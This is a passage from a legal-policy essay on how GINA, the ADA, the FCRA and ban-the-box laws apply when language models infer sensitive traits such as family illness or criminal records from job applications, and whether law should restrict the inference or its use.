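The acquisition ban has six exceptions, and the two that matter most for a model that reads text cover accidental acquisition and public sources. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces GINA against employers, describes them in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acquisition of genetic information* (2014).

A manager does not break the law by overhearing a conversation about an employee's sick father, or by asking "How's your son feeling today?" and getting a detailed answer. But following up by asking whether anyone else in the family has the condition counts as a request. The exception for information learned by accident also covers unsolicited emails, and posts on a social network where the employee has accepted the manager as a contact.

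The exception for public sources covers newspapers, television and the open internet, but not medical databases or court records. It does not protect an employer that searches a public source for genetic information or visits a site where it is likely to find some, such as a discussion group about genetic testing.

An employer's internet search can count as a "request" for genetic information if it is likely to turn up such information, even if the employer does not intend it to. The law firm Littler (2010) reports that the EEOC removed the words "deliberate acquisition" from its draft rule because they suggested that only intentional violations counted.

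The other exceptions cover voluntary wellness programmes, family leave, the monitoring of toxic exposure, and quality control in forensic laboratories. None of the six lifts the ban on using genetic information. If an employer learns by chance that an employee's sister has breast cancer, it still cannot legally hold this against the employee.

Employers must also keep written genetic information in confidential medical files, separate from personnel files, and may disclose it only in limited circumstances. *Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA)* (2025), a fact sheet from the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, states that GINA does not govern how organisations store or share genetic information, which is wrong for employers. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) exempts information from public sources from the disclosure limits.

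### A DNA test that had nothing to do with disease

The best-known case under the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) began in a grocery warehouse in Georgia. In *Lowe v. Atlas Logistics Group Retail Services (Atlanta), LLC* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia wrote that an unknown employee had begun "habitually defecating" in the building. The company asked some of its workers, including Jack Lowe and Dennis Reynolds, for cheek swabs and had a laboratory compare their DNA with DNA from the feces. Venable (2015), a law firm, notes that the results cleared both men and that the EEOC dismissed their complaints. The men then sued.

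The company argued that Congress meant to cover only medical tests, and that this one revealed nothing about anyone's risk of disease. But the statute defines a genetic test as an analysis of DNA or certain other biological material that "detects genotypes, mutations, or chromosomal changes", and the definition doesn't mention disease. The judge ruled for the workers before trial, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Test for 'devious defecator' was unlawful, judge rules* reports. A jury awarded them $2.2 million, but they could have collected only a fraction of this because GINA uses the damages caps of another civil rights law, which allow at most $300,000 per person.

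The workers won even though the company had taken no action against them because of the results. If GINA had restricted only the use of genetic information, they would have had no case.

Other courts have read the definition more narrowly. A court in Virginia held that a wife's multiple sclerosis was not genetic information about her husband, partly because it did not predict his own health. A court in Alabama said the same about an employee's late mother, who had AIDS. Areheart and Roberts argue that both decisions add a requirement that is not in the statute. Their argument seems right, at least about the mother, who is plainly a relative with an illness. All three decisions came from trial courts, whose rulings do not bind other judges.

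### The record

Few people have complained to the EEOC about genetic discrimination. Areheart and Roberts give the number of formal complaints, which the agency calls charges, for each of GINA's first eight full years.

| Year | Charges |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 201 |
| 2011 | 245 |
| 2012 | 280 |
| 2013 | 333 |
| 2014 | 333 |
| 2015 | 257 |
| 2016 | 238 |
| 2017 | 206 |

The EEOC received about 84,000 charges of all kinds in 2017, so roughly one in 400 concerned genetic information.

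Areheart and Roberts also read every federal court decision they could find on a GINA claim up to June 2018. In about 60% of the 184 decisions, the employee had given no facts that could support such a claim. The remaining decisions came from 48 cases that they class as plausible, meaning only that the employee offered some argument that GINA applied. In nine of the 48, people had sued over things such as their race, allergies or own HIV, arguing that anything biological is genetic. Employees had some success in 12 of the 48 cases, but in seven of those they had won only on procedure or the claim was still unresolved.

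The successful cases were mostly about requests for family medical history. In Moraine, Ohio, the fire department required an annual physical with a questionnaire that asked about heart disease in the family. It fired a firefighter who refused to take part, and he sued. The department blamed the doctor for adding the question, but the court held that under GINA an employer is responsible for its agents. An employer that hires an outside company to screen applicants could also be responsible for that company's questions.

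Employees who claimed that an employer had acted on genetic information usually lost. In one case, a staffing agency ended a temporary worker's job after she missed work for breast cancer testing. She had told people there about her family history of the disease, but the appeals court held that a finding of discrimination "would require rank speculation" about what the agency had assumed. A firefighter in Naples, Florida, did better. The city had denied his workers' compensation claim and, as few employers do, had cited his "genetic information and family medical history" as the reason.

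Areheart and Roberts found no successful claim that an employer had discriminated because of a genetic test result, the problem Congress meant to prevent. In places they write that there were no such claims, but their footnotes mention two that failed. This could mean that the law deterred employers, that very few ever wanted to discriminate this way, or that victims settled privately or never found out. The court record doesn't show which explanation is right. Very few of the 48 cases involved rejected job applicants, who seldom learn why they were turned down.

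Many people did not know that they had these rights. In a 2011 national survey, 16% of Americans were aware of GINA. A smaller online survey of 295 people found that 9% had heard of it and 3% understood what it covered. In a third survey, of 1,699 people, nearly half had heard of it. The samples were very different, so these figures do not show a trend. Of 401 family doctors, 54.5% knew nothing about the law. Congress had hoped the law would make people less afraid of genetic testing, but it was unlikely to reassure people who had never heard of it. Testing rates stayed largely flat for most of the decade.

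GINA also has several large gaps:

- It does not cover life insurance, disability insurance or long-term care insurance, though some states do.
- It exempts employers with fewer than 15 employees, and the military.
- It does not allow claims of disparate impact, in which a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage. Areheart and Roberts give the example of a minimum height, which could exclude people by genes that also affect their risk of heart disease.
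- It does not protect people because of an illness they already have.

Federal genetic nondiscrimination law does not allow disparate-impact claims. This matters for language models because a hiring system could learn to reject people with a certain genetic risk even if nobody had asked about that risk or recorded it. Congress planned for a commission to reconsider this gap in 2014, but the commission had still not met by 2019.

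Because GINA excludes existing illness, people with the first faint signs of a disease may be protected by neither GINA nor disability law. Under the regulation, a disease is "manifested" once a suitable doctor has diagnosed it or reasonably could, unless the diagnosis would rest mainly on genetic information. GINA therefore protects a healthy person who carries the gene for Huntington's disease, but once her symptoms begin, it no longer protects her from discrimination based on the disease itself. A woman in Chicago lost her GINA claim because she had told the court that her psychosis was a symptom of Huntington's.

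### GINA as a model for employee privacy

Areheart and Roberts conclude that GINA has done little against discrimination but works fairly well as a privacy law, and that lawmakers should copy its acquisition ban. Employers' motives are hard to prove, they argue, so it is easier to stop employers from obtaining sensitive information than from acting on it. A ban on acquisition also prevents unconscious bias, since managers cannot be influenced by what they don't know. And prying can be harmful in itself, as the warehouse jury evidently thought.

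American law lets employers obtain a lot of other sensitive information. In 2016 the health analytics company Castlight advertised a service that estimated how many of an employer's staff were pregnant or trying to conceive. It used clues such as age, searches on its health app and whether a woman had stopped filling her birth control prescription. Castlight's policy was to give employers only totals, and only for groups of at least 40, but Areheart and Roberts point out that no law stopped it from giving employers the women's names.

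They suggest two ways to extend GINA's approach. Congress could ban employers from requesting, requiring or buying information about other protected traits, such as pregnancy and religion. Or it could restrict access to sensitive information more generally, including browsing histories and social media profiles, whether or not it concerns a protected trait. They prefer the broader approach, because employers also want to know things that discrimination law doesn't cover.

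One objection is that employers sometimes need sensitive information, for example to adapt a job for a disabled employee. Areheart and Roberts would let employees volunteer it. Another objection is that race and sex are usually obvious. Areheart and Roberts reply that some people's race or sex is not obvious, and that many disabilities are hidden.

The legal scholar Mark Rothstein has made a more practical objection. After offering someone a job, an employer may ask for their complete medical records, which are full of family history that is hard to remove. This objection is probably weaker now, because the family history is usually stated outright, and software is much better at removing stated facts than at preventing inferences.

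Language models raise a more serious problem, which Areheart and Roberts partly anticipated. They cite apps that assess people's mental health from the words in their text messages, and suggest that an employer could use similar technology to detect an employee's neurological decline before the employee knew of it. This would involve no genetic information, so they propose protecting more kinds of information.

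A ban modeled on GINA's acquisition ban would help only in part, because GINA's applies to employers who "request, require, or purchase" information, and an employer whose model infers an illness from a cover letter does none of these. Lawmakers cannot deny employers access to the letter, since reading it is part of hiring. Washington's health privacy act solves the wording problem by defining "collect" to include "infer", but an applicant would still have to find out about the inference. The employees who won under GINA could often point to a questionnaire containing the forbidden question, so their success does not show that a ban on silent inference would be as easy to enforce.

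### Two notes about job applicants

Suppose an employer with 200 staff uses a language model to summarise job applications. One applicant explains in her cover letter that she worked part-time last year to look after her mother, and the model's summary includes "cares for mother with early Alzheimer's disease". Another applicant does not mention anyone's health, but he writes in short sentences, uses vague nouns and repeats himself. His summary includes "writing suggests early neurological illness".

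| Under GINA | The mother's Alzheimer's | The applicant's own supposed illness |
|---|---|---|
| Is the note genetic information? | Yes | No |
| Is it illegal to obtain it? | Only if the employer went looking for it | No |
| Must the employer keep it confidential? | Yes | No |
| Is it illegal to reject the applicant because of it? | Yes | No |

The first note is genetic information because it concerns a parent's illness. GINA covers any "information about" a relative's illness, so it makes little difference whether the letter names the disease or the model infers it from a remark that her mother no longer recognises the neighbours. The law is less clear if the model guessed wrong and the mother is merely absent-minded. Areheart and Roberts argue that GINA should protect people from an employer's mistaken beliefs, as disability law does, but the statute's text does not settle the point.

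The employer probably did not break the law by obtaining the note, because the applicant volunteered the information. The answer could be different if the application form asked about illness in the family, or if the employer told the model to look for it. The regulation counts some internet searches, and searches of someone's belongings for genetic information, as requests for that information. A court could treat an instruction to search cover letters for it the same way, though none appears to have considered the question.

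If the employer rejects her because of the note, it breaks the law no matter how it got the information. She would have trouble proving that the note was the reason, as the temporary worker did. The employer might also say it was worried about her hours, not her genes. If the model's summary goes straight to the hiring manager, the employer may have broken the confidentiality rule even if nobody acts on the note.

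GINA does not cover the second note, because nobody analysed the man's DNA and the guess is not about a relative. If he has a neurological illness that a doctor could diagnose, the statute excludes it because it has already manifested. If he is healthy, the note is a wrong guess about his own health, which is not genetic information either. Even an accurate forecast that he will develop dementia in ten years, which would give the employer much the same information as a genetic test, would fall outside the definition, so he would have to rely on disability law.

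The answer could change if the model had drawn on family history. Suppose the man's letter mentions that his father has Parkinson's disease, and the model considers this along with his prose. The father's illness is genetic information, so a rejection based on the model's guess might be partly "because of" it. Areheart and Roberts think an employer might similarly violate GINA by buying predictions from a data company that mines family history, even if the company sells only the predictions, depending on what they reveal. Someone could test whether the father's illness affected the guess by running the model again on the same letter without the sentence about him.

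### Canada and Australia

Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 applies to many more organisations than GINA but covers less information. The act makes it a crime to require a genetic test, or the results of one, as a condition of a contract or of providing goods or services, and this applies to life insurers. Companies also need a person's written consent to collect or use the results. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of C$1 million. Quebec's government challenged the act as an intrusion on the provinces' powers, but the Supreme Court of Canada upheld it by five votes to four in 2020, and it remains in force.

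The Canadian offences cover only genetic tests, which the act defines as analyses of DNA, RNA or chromosomes for purposes such as predicting or diagnosing disease. An insurer can still ask whether an applicant's mother has Alzheimer's, and neither of the model's notes would count as a test result. The warehouse's cheek swabs might not have counted as genetic tests either, because their purpose was not medical. The act also added "genetic characteristics" to the Canadian Human Rights Act, which bans discrimination by the federal government and in federally regulated industries such as banking. That phrase might cover family history, but the act does not define it.

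Australia has no equivalent of GINA for employers, but its Disability Discrimination Act of 1992 defines disability unusually broadly. The definition includes a disability that a person may have in the future, including because of a genetic predisposition, and one that others only believe the person has. An Australian employer that rejected the second applicant because a model inferred a disability from his prose could therefore break the law even if he did not yet have the disability or never developed it.

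The Australian act exempts insurers that rely on reasonable statistical evidence, which allowed life insurers to use genetic test results. In 2019 the industry agreed not to ask for these results for policies below certain limits, such as A$500,000 of life cover. In September 2024 the government announced that it would ban life insurers from using the results by law. It introduced a bill in November 2025, which was still before Parliament at the end of that year. The ban would cover only genetic tests, so life insurers could still ask about the illnesses of an applicant's parents.

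## What do disability and criminal-record laws teach?

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 would probably help a healthy man whose cover letter led a model to suspect a neurological illness, though GINA would not. The ADA restricts what employers with at least 15 staff may find out about people's health and what they may do with the information.

### Medical questions and mistaken beliefs

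Under the U.S. Code, what an employer may ask depends on how far the hiring process has gone.

| Stage | What the employer may do |
|---|---|
| Before a job offer | Ask whether the applicant can do the job's tasks, but not whether they have a disability or how severe it is. No medical examinations |
| After an offer, before the job starts | Require a medical examination, if everyone entering the same kind of job has one |
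| During employment | Ask medical questions only if they are job-related and necessary for the business |

Before making a job offer, an interviewer may ask whether an applicant can lift 20 kilograms, but not whether she has a bad back. Leaving medical questions until after the offer makes discrimination easier to prove. If an employer offers someone a job, sees her medical results and then withdraws the offer, she has a good idea why. If a model guesses at illnesses while sorting applications, a rejected applicant has no such clue.

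The ADA also protects people whom an employer "regards as" having an impairment. They have to show that the employer treated them worse because of the perceived impairment, but not that the impairment exists or that the employer thought it limited them. The clause excludes impairments that are both minor and expected to last six months or less, and it does not entitle anyone to adjustments at work. An employer that read "writing suggests early neurological illness" and rejected the man for that reason would probably be breaking the law even though he is well.

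The clause may not cover predictions of future illness. The railway Burlington Northern Santa Fe refused to hire a man because it thought his weight put him at high risk of diabetes, heart disease and sleep apnoea. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled for the railway because the company had not believed he already had any of these conditions. A note predicting that an applicant will develop dementia in ten years could therefore fall outside both GINA and the ADA.

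The clause also fits poorly if the system never writes a note and just ranks the man lower because his prose resembles that of people with dementia. It is unclear whether anyone has then "regarded" him as ill. People who do have a disability can also challenge selection criteria that tend to screen them out, which the ADA forbids unless the criteria are job-related and necessary. They can do so without proving what anyone believed, but GINA does not allow this kind of claim.

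### Is a model's reading a medical examination?

No court appears to have decided whether an employer makes a medical inquiry when it uses a model to analyse an application. The ADA forbids "inquiries of a job applicant", which most naturally means questions put to the applicant, and an employer can run a letter through a model without asking the applicant anything. But the ADA also forbids medical examinations before an offer, and the EEOC has long defined these as procedures or tests that seek information about someone's impairments or health. Using a model could fit that definition even if the employer never asks the applicant about their health.

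The closest precedent is a 2005 federal appeals court decision about a written test. The retailer Rent-A-Center required employees who wanted promotion to take the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, which psychologists also use to diagnose mental illness. The company said it had scored the answers only for work-related traits, but the court held that the test was still a medical examination because it was designed, at least in part, to reveal mental illness. A general-purpose language model is not designed for that purpose, so a court would probably look at what the employer told it to do. Telling the model to look for signs of illness seems close to a medical examination, while telling it to summarise a letter does not, even if the summary mentions an illness.

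In *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software* (2022), the EEOC advised that an employer would violate the ADA if, before making an offer, it used an AI tool that could identify applicants' medical conditions. But it said that asking whether an applicant's friends would call them optimistic is not a medical question, even though the answer might be related to depression. HR Policy Association's *EEOC Issues First Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) summarised the concern as tools that result in applicants having to provide medical information. An applicant who sends an ordinary cover letter does not have to provide any. The ADA has not changed, but Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC has since deleted guidance on AI hiring tools that it had cited in court.

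The main lawsuit over AI hiring, *Mobley v. Workday*, now includes a claim about inferred disability. Workday sells software that screens job applicants for other companies. One plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, alleges that the software can pick up "proxy indicators" of illness, such as gaps in employment. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that the judge refused in June to dismiss this claim. Workday denies the allegations and says its technology looks only at qualifications.

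The ruling is limited. Workday argued only that the plaintiff could not add the new allegations at that stage, as lawyers at Duane Morris point out, and did not dispute that they would amount to discrimination if true. The plaintiffs still have to prove that the software does what they allege. Their claim is also about use, so it will not resolve the question about medical inquiries.

### The Fair Credit Reporting Act

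Employers usually learn about criminal records from background-check companies, which must follow the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970. The act covers reports for employment and insurance as well as credit. An employer must tell the applicant in a separate document that it may obtain a report, and get written permission. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, it must give them a copy and a summary of their rights. The company that compiled the report must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy", and normally has 30 days to investigate if the applicant disputes something in it.

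These duties would help people find out what a system has guessed about them. A job applicant who received a copy of a report containing the words "probably has a criminal record" could challenge that guess before the employer turned them down.

But the act applies only if a "consumer reporting agency" supplied the report. Broadly, this is a company that, for a fee, regularly gathers or evaluates information about people to supply reports on them to others. The report must also bear on something like the person's character, reputation or personal characteristics, and someone must use it, or expect to use it, for a purpose such as hiring.

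The act doesn't cover an employer that runs a model on the job applications it receives, because nobody else has supplied a report. A company that collects people's social media posts, has a model assess them and sells the results to employers is probably covered. In 2012 the data broker Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle the FTC's charges that it had marketed to recruiters profiles compiled partly from social networks, without following the act.

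The hard case is a vendor that evaluates applications for an employer. In January 2026, two job applicants sued Eightfold AI, which scores and ranks candidates with its own large language model, according to Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026). They argue that its scores are consumer reports. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports that they also allege it collects data from online sources, including social media profiles. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the system labels people with terms such as "team player" and "introvert".

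Eightfold replies that it only makes software that employers use internally to analyse information that applicants provide, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The outcome may depend largely on whether Eightfold adds outside data. The case was undecided at the start of October, according to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, advised in 2024 that algorithmic hiring scores can be consumer reports, but withdrew that advice in 2025.

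If the act does apply, a vendor that guessed at a person's criminal record from their writing, instead of checking official records, would struggle to claim that it had tried for maximum possible accuracy. That standard would be harder to apply to a label like "introvert", because there is no record to check it against.

### Banning the box

"Ban-the-box" laws delay when employers can ask about criminal records. They are named for the box that applicants tick on a form if they have a conviction. Most of these laws still allow a background check later, on the theory that an employer who has met someone is less likely to reject them automatically. *Ban-the-Box Laws* (Kaestner and Wang, 2024) reports that 37 states and 150 cities and counties had some version by 2021, though only 15 states covered private employers. A federal law has applied to federal agencies and their contractors since 2021.

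Some laws also limit what an employer may do after the check, for example by letting it withdraw an offer only if the conviction is relevant to the job. These laws restrict both acquiring and using the information. The restriction on acquisition, like GINA's ban on requests, may not cover a model's guess from a cover letter. New York City's law, for instance, covers questions to applicants and searches for their records.

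The laws could also harm applicants who have no record. If employers cannot see who has one, they may avoid groups in which they think records are common, which is a form of statistical discrimination. Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested this by sending about 15,000 applications from fictitious young men for entry-level jobs in New Jersey and New York City, mostly in restaurants and shops. They sent applications before and after ban-the-box laws took effect there in 2015. Each employer received pairs of applications, one with a typically Black name and one with a typically white name. The researchers randomly gave some applicants a felony conviction for a minor drug or property crime.

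Where employers asked about criminal records, applicants without a record received 63% more callbacks than applicants with one. The table shows callback rates from the 2016 draft of *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* for businesses that had to remove that question from their applications.

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Before the law, no conviction | 13.8% | 12.7% |
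| Before the law, felony conviction | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Before the law, all | 11.3% | 10.5% |
| After the law, all | 15.0% | 11.0% |

After the law, employers called white applicants back slightly more often than they had called back white applicants with clean records before it. The rate for Black applicants fell between the earlier rates for Black applicants with and without records. Businesses that had never asked about records showed no similar change, so the time of year does not explain the difference. In the published version, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than Black applicants before the laws and 43% more afterwards.

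Random assignment makes this strong evidence about callbacks, although the estimate is not very precise. In the draft, the increase in the gap was statistically significant in the main analyses but just short of significance in several alternative ones. The applicants were fictitious and could not attend interviews, so the experiment did not measure hiring.

### Who got the jobs

*The unintended consequences of “ban the box”* (Doleac and Hansen, 2018) looked instead at employment, using the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey, to track men aged 25 to 34 without college degrees as different places adopted the laws between 2004 and 2014. Employment fell by 3.4 percentage points among Black men and 2.3 points among Hispanic men, though the drop among Hispanic men was only marginally significant.

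Some details fit statistical discrimination. The effect on Black men was smaller where they made up more of the population, perhaps because employers there could not fill their jobs without them. It was larger when unemployment was high and employers could be choosier. Older Black men without degrees, who are less likely to have been in prison recently, were more likely to have jobs after the laws than before.

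Later research has cast doubt on the size of the effect and on whether it existed. Burton and Wasser's *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (2025) corrected mistakes in the coding of the laws. After the corrections, the effect still appeared in the Current Population Survey but not in the American Community Survey, which is much larger and should have been better at detecting it. Kaestner and Wang extended the study period to 2019, by which time many more of the laws covered private employers.

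| Study | Survey and period | Change in employment of young Black men without degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Doleac and Hansen | Current Population Survey, 2004–2014 | −3.4 points |
| Kaestner and Wang | Current Population Survey, 2004–2014 | −3 to −4 points, marginally significant |
| Kaestner and Wang | Current Population Survey, 2014–2019 | +2 points, not significant |
| Kaestner and Wang | Current Population Survey, 2004–2019 | −2 points, not significant |
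| Burton and Wasser | American Community Survey | No significant effect |

Kaestner and Wang also found that the early drop came mainly from laws that applied only to state government jobs. They consider the estimated effect of these laws implausibly large and suspect it is spurious. They suggest that weak enforcement may explain why the laws overall had so little effect. In one survey of the Minneapolis area, 21% of businesses still asked about criminal records on their forms in 2016.

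The laws may not have done much for people with records either. Weiss, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?*, summarise four earlier studies. One found no effect on employment in Seattle, and another found that earnings fell slightly in Massachusetts. But a third found that employment rose in high-crime neighbourhoods, and the fourth found that public-sector employment of people with records rose by 4–18%.

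Weiss and colleagues studied 22,946 background checks from a Texas medical university that voluntarily dropped the criminal-record question in 2014. Afterwards, people with records were no more likely than before to reach the conditional-offer stage. The researchers suspect that managers began to rely more on personality traits associated with some offences. The study had no data on race and covered only one employer.

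The callback experiment supports the mechanism more strongly than any of these studies supports its effect on employment. Similar patterns have appeared when employers gained or lost access to other information. Econofact reports that Black job-seekers became 7% to 16% less likely to find work when laws stopped employers from checking credit histories, and that employment of low-skilled Black men rose by 7% to 30% when employers could test for drugs.

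The legal scholar Noah Zatz, in *Ban the Box and Perverse Consequences*, objects that the argument against these laws wrongly blames them for employers' stereotyping of Black applicants. Federal law already forbids this stereotyping, even if the generalisation is statistically true. The generalisation may also be false for the people who apply. *Barred from Employment* (Bushway, Cabreros and colleagues, 2022) estimates that 46% of unemployed American men have a conviction by the age of 35, and that the figure varies only slightly by race. An employer who relied on the large racial differences in the general population would be using the wrong base rate.

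### Group averages and individual cues

A language model can use more than someone's group to guess a fact the law hides, and this changes who is harmed by hiding it. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and 250 people in Group A and 100 in Group B have criminal records. The employer rejects anyone it thinks has more than a 20% chance of having a record. If it knows only each applicant's group, it estimates a 25% chance for everyone in Group A and a 10% chance for everyone in Group B, so it rejects all of Group A and nobody in Group B.

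Suppose a model detects a cue that appears in the applications of 40% of people with records and 10% of people without them. In Group A, 100 people with records and 75 without have the cue, so an applicant with the cue has a 57% chance of having a record, compared with 18% for an applicant without it. In Group B, the chances are 31% and 7%. The employer now rejects applicants with the cue in both groups.

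| What the employer knows | Rejected despite having no record | Interviewed despite having a record |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's record | 0 | 0 |
| Only the group | 750, all in Group A | 100, all in Group B |
| The group and the cue | 165 (75 in A, 90 in B) | 210 (150 in A, 60 in B) |

In this example the cue spares most of the innocent people in Group A. But the more accurate the cue, the closer the employer gets to the first row, where nobody with a record gets an interview, which is what ban-the-box laws exist to prevent. A very accurate model would defeat the law's purpose without discriminating by race, while an inaccurate one would reject people for records they do not have. Without measurements of how accurate such guesses are, it is unclear which problem would be worse.

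The employers in Agan and Starr's experiment made little use of individual cues. The researchers also randomly gave some applicants an equivalency certificate instead of a high school diploma, and some a year-long gap in employment. Both are associated with criminal records, but neither significantly affected callbacks before or after the laws. A hiring manager skimming forms may not think much about such a gap, but a model could combine it with dozens of other weak cues, which is close to what the plaintiff accuses Workday of doing with disability.

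If a model relies on such cues, racial discrimination law becomes harder to apply. Rejecting people because they are Black is plainly illegal, but challenging a rejection based on a cue that is more common among Black applicants usually requires a claim of disparate impact. According to Mills, the US Justice Department argued in June 2026 that the EEOC's guidelines on such claims conflict with federal employment law. Fourteen state attorneys general replied in September that the claims remain valid.

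The economic explanation for the callback results may not apply to models. Employers avoid people who might have records because interviews take time and money. A model doesn't bear those costs, and it might respond to race in the same way whether or not the form shows a criminal record. It might also favour Black applicants, as the models tested by Karvonen and Marks favoured candidates with typically Black names. There appears to be no published test of whether hiding criminal records changes how a model treats Black and white applicants. Such a test would be much cheaper than the original experiment, because a researcher could give a model the same 15,000 applications with and without the answer about convictions, then compare the racial gaps in its responses.

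## Should law restrict the inference or its use?

If a model can guess a fact that the law hides, such as a criminal record, lawmakers can restrict the guessing too, or they can let organisations guess and restrict what they do with the result.

### The case for regulating use

Daniel Solove makes the best-known argument for basing the law on what organisations do with data. In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), he calls laws built on lists of sensitive data "a dead end". If such a law protects only data that state a sensitive fact, companies can infer the same fact from unprotected data. If it also protects data from which someone could infer a sensitive fact, it covers nearly all personal data, and most organisations are breaking it. Solove concludes that duties should depend on how much harm and risk an organisation's conduct creates. A record of someone buying hay fever tablets is harmless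 when a pharmacy uses it to restock its shelves, but may be harmful when an employer buys it.

In the 2026 essay, Solove adds that inference undermines consent. Privacy notices tell people which data a company collects, and people agree or refuse on that basis. A shopper who lets a store record that she bought unscented lotion has not knowingly told it that she is pregnant. This criticism is weaker in Colorado, where a company must ask for consent to the sensitive inference itself, though many people will accept that request without reading it too.

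Solove's proposal goes beyond restricting use, because it would also regulate collecting and transferring data when doing so is risky. A list of men who are probably gay creates a serious risk before anyone uses it, so a law based on harm and risk could forbid compiling it.

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *Rethinking Sensitive Data in the Age of AI* (2025) also argues that law should focus on sensitive uses instead of sensitive categories. The centre is a think tank within the law firm Hunton, and its funders include more than 85 member companies, many of which would presumably benefit from looser rules. Some of the paper's examples are still persuasive. A self-driving car needs to distinguish a person in a wheelchair from a person sitting down, which means inferring a disability, and it can't ask every pedestrian for consent. A bank that wants to check whether its software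 unfairly refuses mortgages to one ethnic group needs to know its applicants' ethnicity. The paper is less persuasive when it suggests that privacy law stops hospitals from using health data in chatbots without explicit consent, because the GDPR has a separate exception for health care.

Under the centre's proposal, companies would assess the risk of each use, considering the data, the purpose, who is involved and what safeguards they have. Some kinds of data might start out as "likely sensitive", but a company could rebut this with its own assessment. The problem is that each company would judge whether its own use of the data is dangerous. Target might well have classed its baby coupons as low-risk. Even this paper would restrict some inference, since it recommends controls that stop models from producing unauthorised profiles of people.

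### The case for limiting the inference

An inference can hurt someone before any organisation makes a decision about them. Holder (2020) argues in *What We Don't Know They Know* that people should have the strongest available rights over inferences about them, because a guess can damage their dignity and reputation just as a disclosed fact can, and can also threaten their safety or livelihood. Holder considers women, LGBTQ people and people of colour especially exposed. If a teenager's father learns from a store's coupons that she is pregnant, the store has not refused her anything, so a law against discriminatory decisions would not help her.

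It is harder to say whether a guess harms anyone if no person ever sees it. One argument that such a guess can do harm relies on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which it was shared. A patient tells a doctor about an illness on the understanding that the doctor will not tell the patient's employer. *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* (Ogbogu, 2026) applies this theory to the commuter who complained about a hook turn. People who chat on Reddit do not expect to disclose their demographic details to anyone who can analyse their posts, so the inference violates the norms of the forum even if it has no further consequences. But the theory supports only rules that vary with the setting, since a doctor who notices early dementia in a patient's speech is doing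 what the patient came for.

Limits on inference can also make wrongdoing easier to prove, an argument Areheart and Roberts make about bans on acquiring information. If the law lets an employer keep the label "probably pregnant" in an applicant's file, the employer can insist that it rejected her for another reason. It is much easier to prove that the employer has the label than that it rejected her because of it.

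Finally, a use restriction has to anticipate who will obtain a stored guess and what they will do with it. A chatbot may save "probably diabetic" to improve its recipes, but someone else can later obtain the note through a sale, a hack or a court order, perhaps in a country where the harmful use is legal. Not saving the note prevents this misuse.

### What ChatGPT users objected to

A study of 18 ChatGPT users by Monteiro and colleagues provides some evidence on which of these things people mind. Each participant rated about 12 inferences from their own chats, half chosen by the participant and half scored as especially sensitive by the researchers' software. Participants mostly reacted with curiosity. They considered 77% of the 215 inferences accurate and rated their comfort at about 4 out of 5 on average.

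Still, 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They rated 22 of the uncomfortable inferences as inaccurate and 15 as accurate. One of the inaccurate ones attributed to the participant a detail from a job advertisement they had pasted into the chat. Participants were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them, which averaged 1.74 for comfort, than with intrusive inferences that didn't, which averaged 3.17.

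Comfort also depended on who would use the inference.

| Who would use it, and why | All inferences | About relationships | About interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers, to target advertisements | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Other companies' tools, to act for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

These preferences fit rules about recipients and uses better than a general ban on inference. But the sample was tiny and skewed young, and the participants were Americans who knew a lot about AI and were willing to run their chat histories through a research tool. The inferences came from the researchers' software, so ChatGPT might have drawn different ones. Each question also combined a recipient with a purpose, so the scores can't show whether people objected to advertisers as recipients or to advertising as a use.

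Averages are also a poor guide to how much protection a minority needs. One participant felt violated by an accurate inference about gender identity from a chat about legal records, and mentioned the political climate. Accurate guesses may be dangerous for only a few people, but a law on sensitive traits exists largely to protect them.

### Which inferences a rule can reach

A rule is enforceable only if someone can check whether an organisation has broken it. This makes it hard to restrict inferences in a model's internal activity, which usually only the developer can examine. A company also has little control over what a model computes as it processes text, so the only sure way to comply with such a rule might be to keep personal text out of the model entirely.

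The law can more easily address an inference that affects the output without being stated, but only by checking whether people with and without the trait get different results. A law that forbids those differences is, in practice, a restriction on use. If the law also banned the inference itself, a person bringing a claim under that ban would also have to prove that the model made the inference.

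Inference restrictions work best on guesses that a system states or stores. Lawmakers can forbid an employer from asking a model which applicants are ill, and a log of the employer's prompts would show whether it did. They can also forbid a company from saving such guesses and let regulators inspect its files. Restrictions on inference and restrictions on use can therefore complement each other, since each can cover guesses that the other mostly misses.

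### Four cases

The table compares a ban on inferring sensitive traits with a ban on using them harmfully.

| | Ban on the inference | Ban on harmful uses |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot notices suicidal thoughts | It can offer help only if the user states them | It can offer help |
| An advertiser targets pregnant women | It has to drop its list of pregnant women | It can continue, unless the law counts advertising as harmful |
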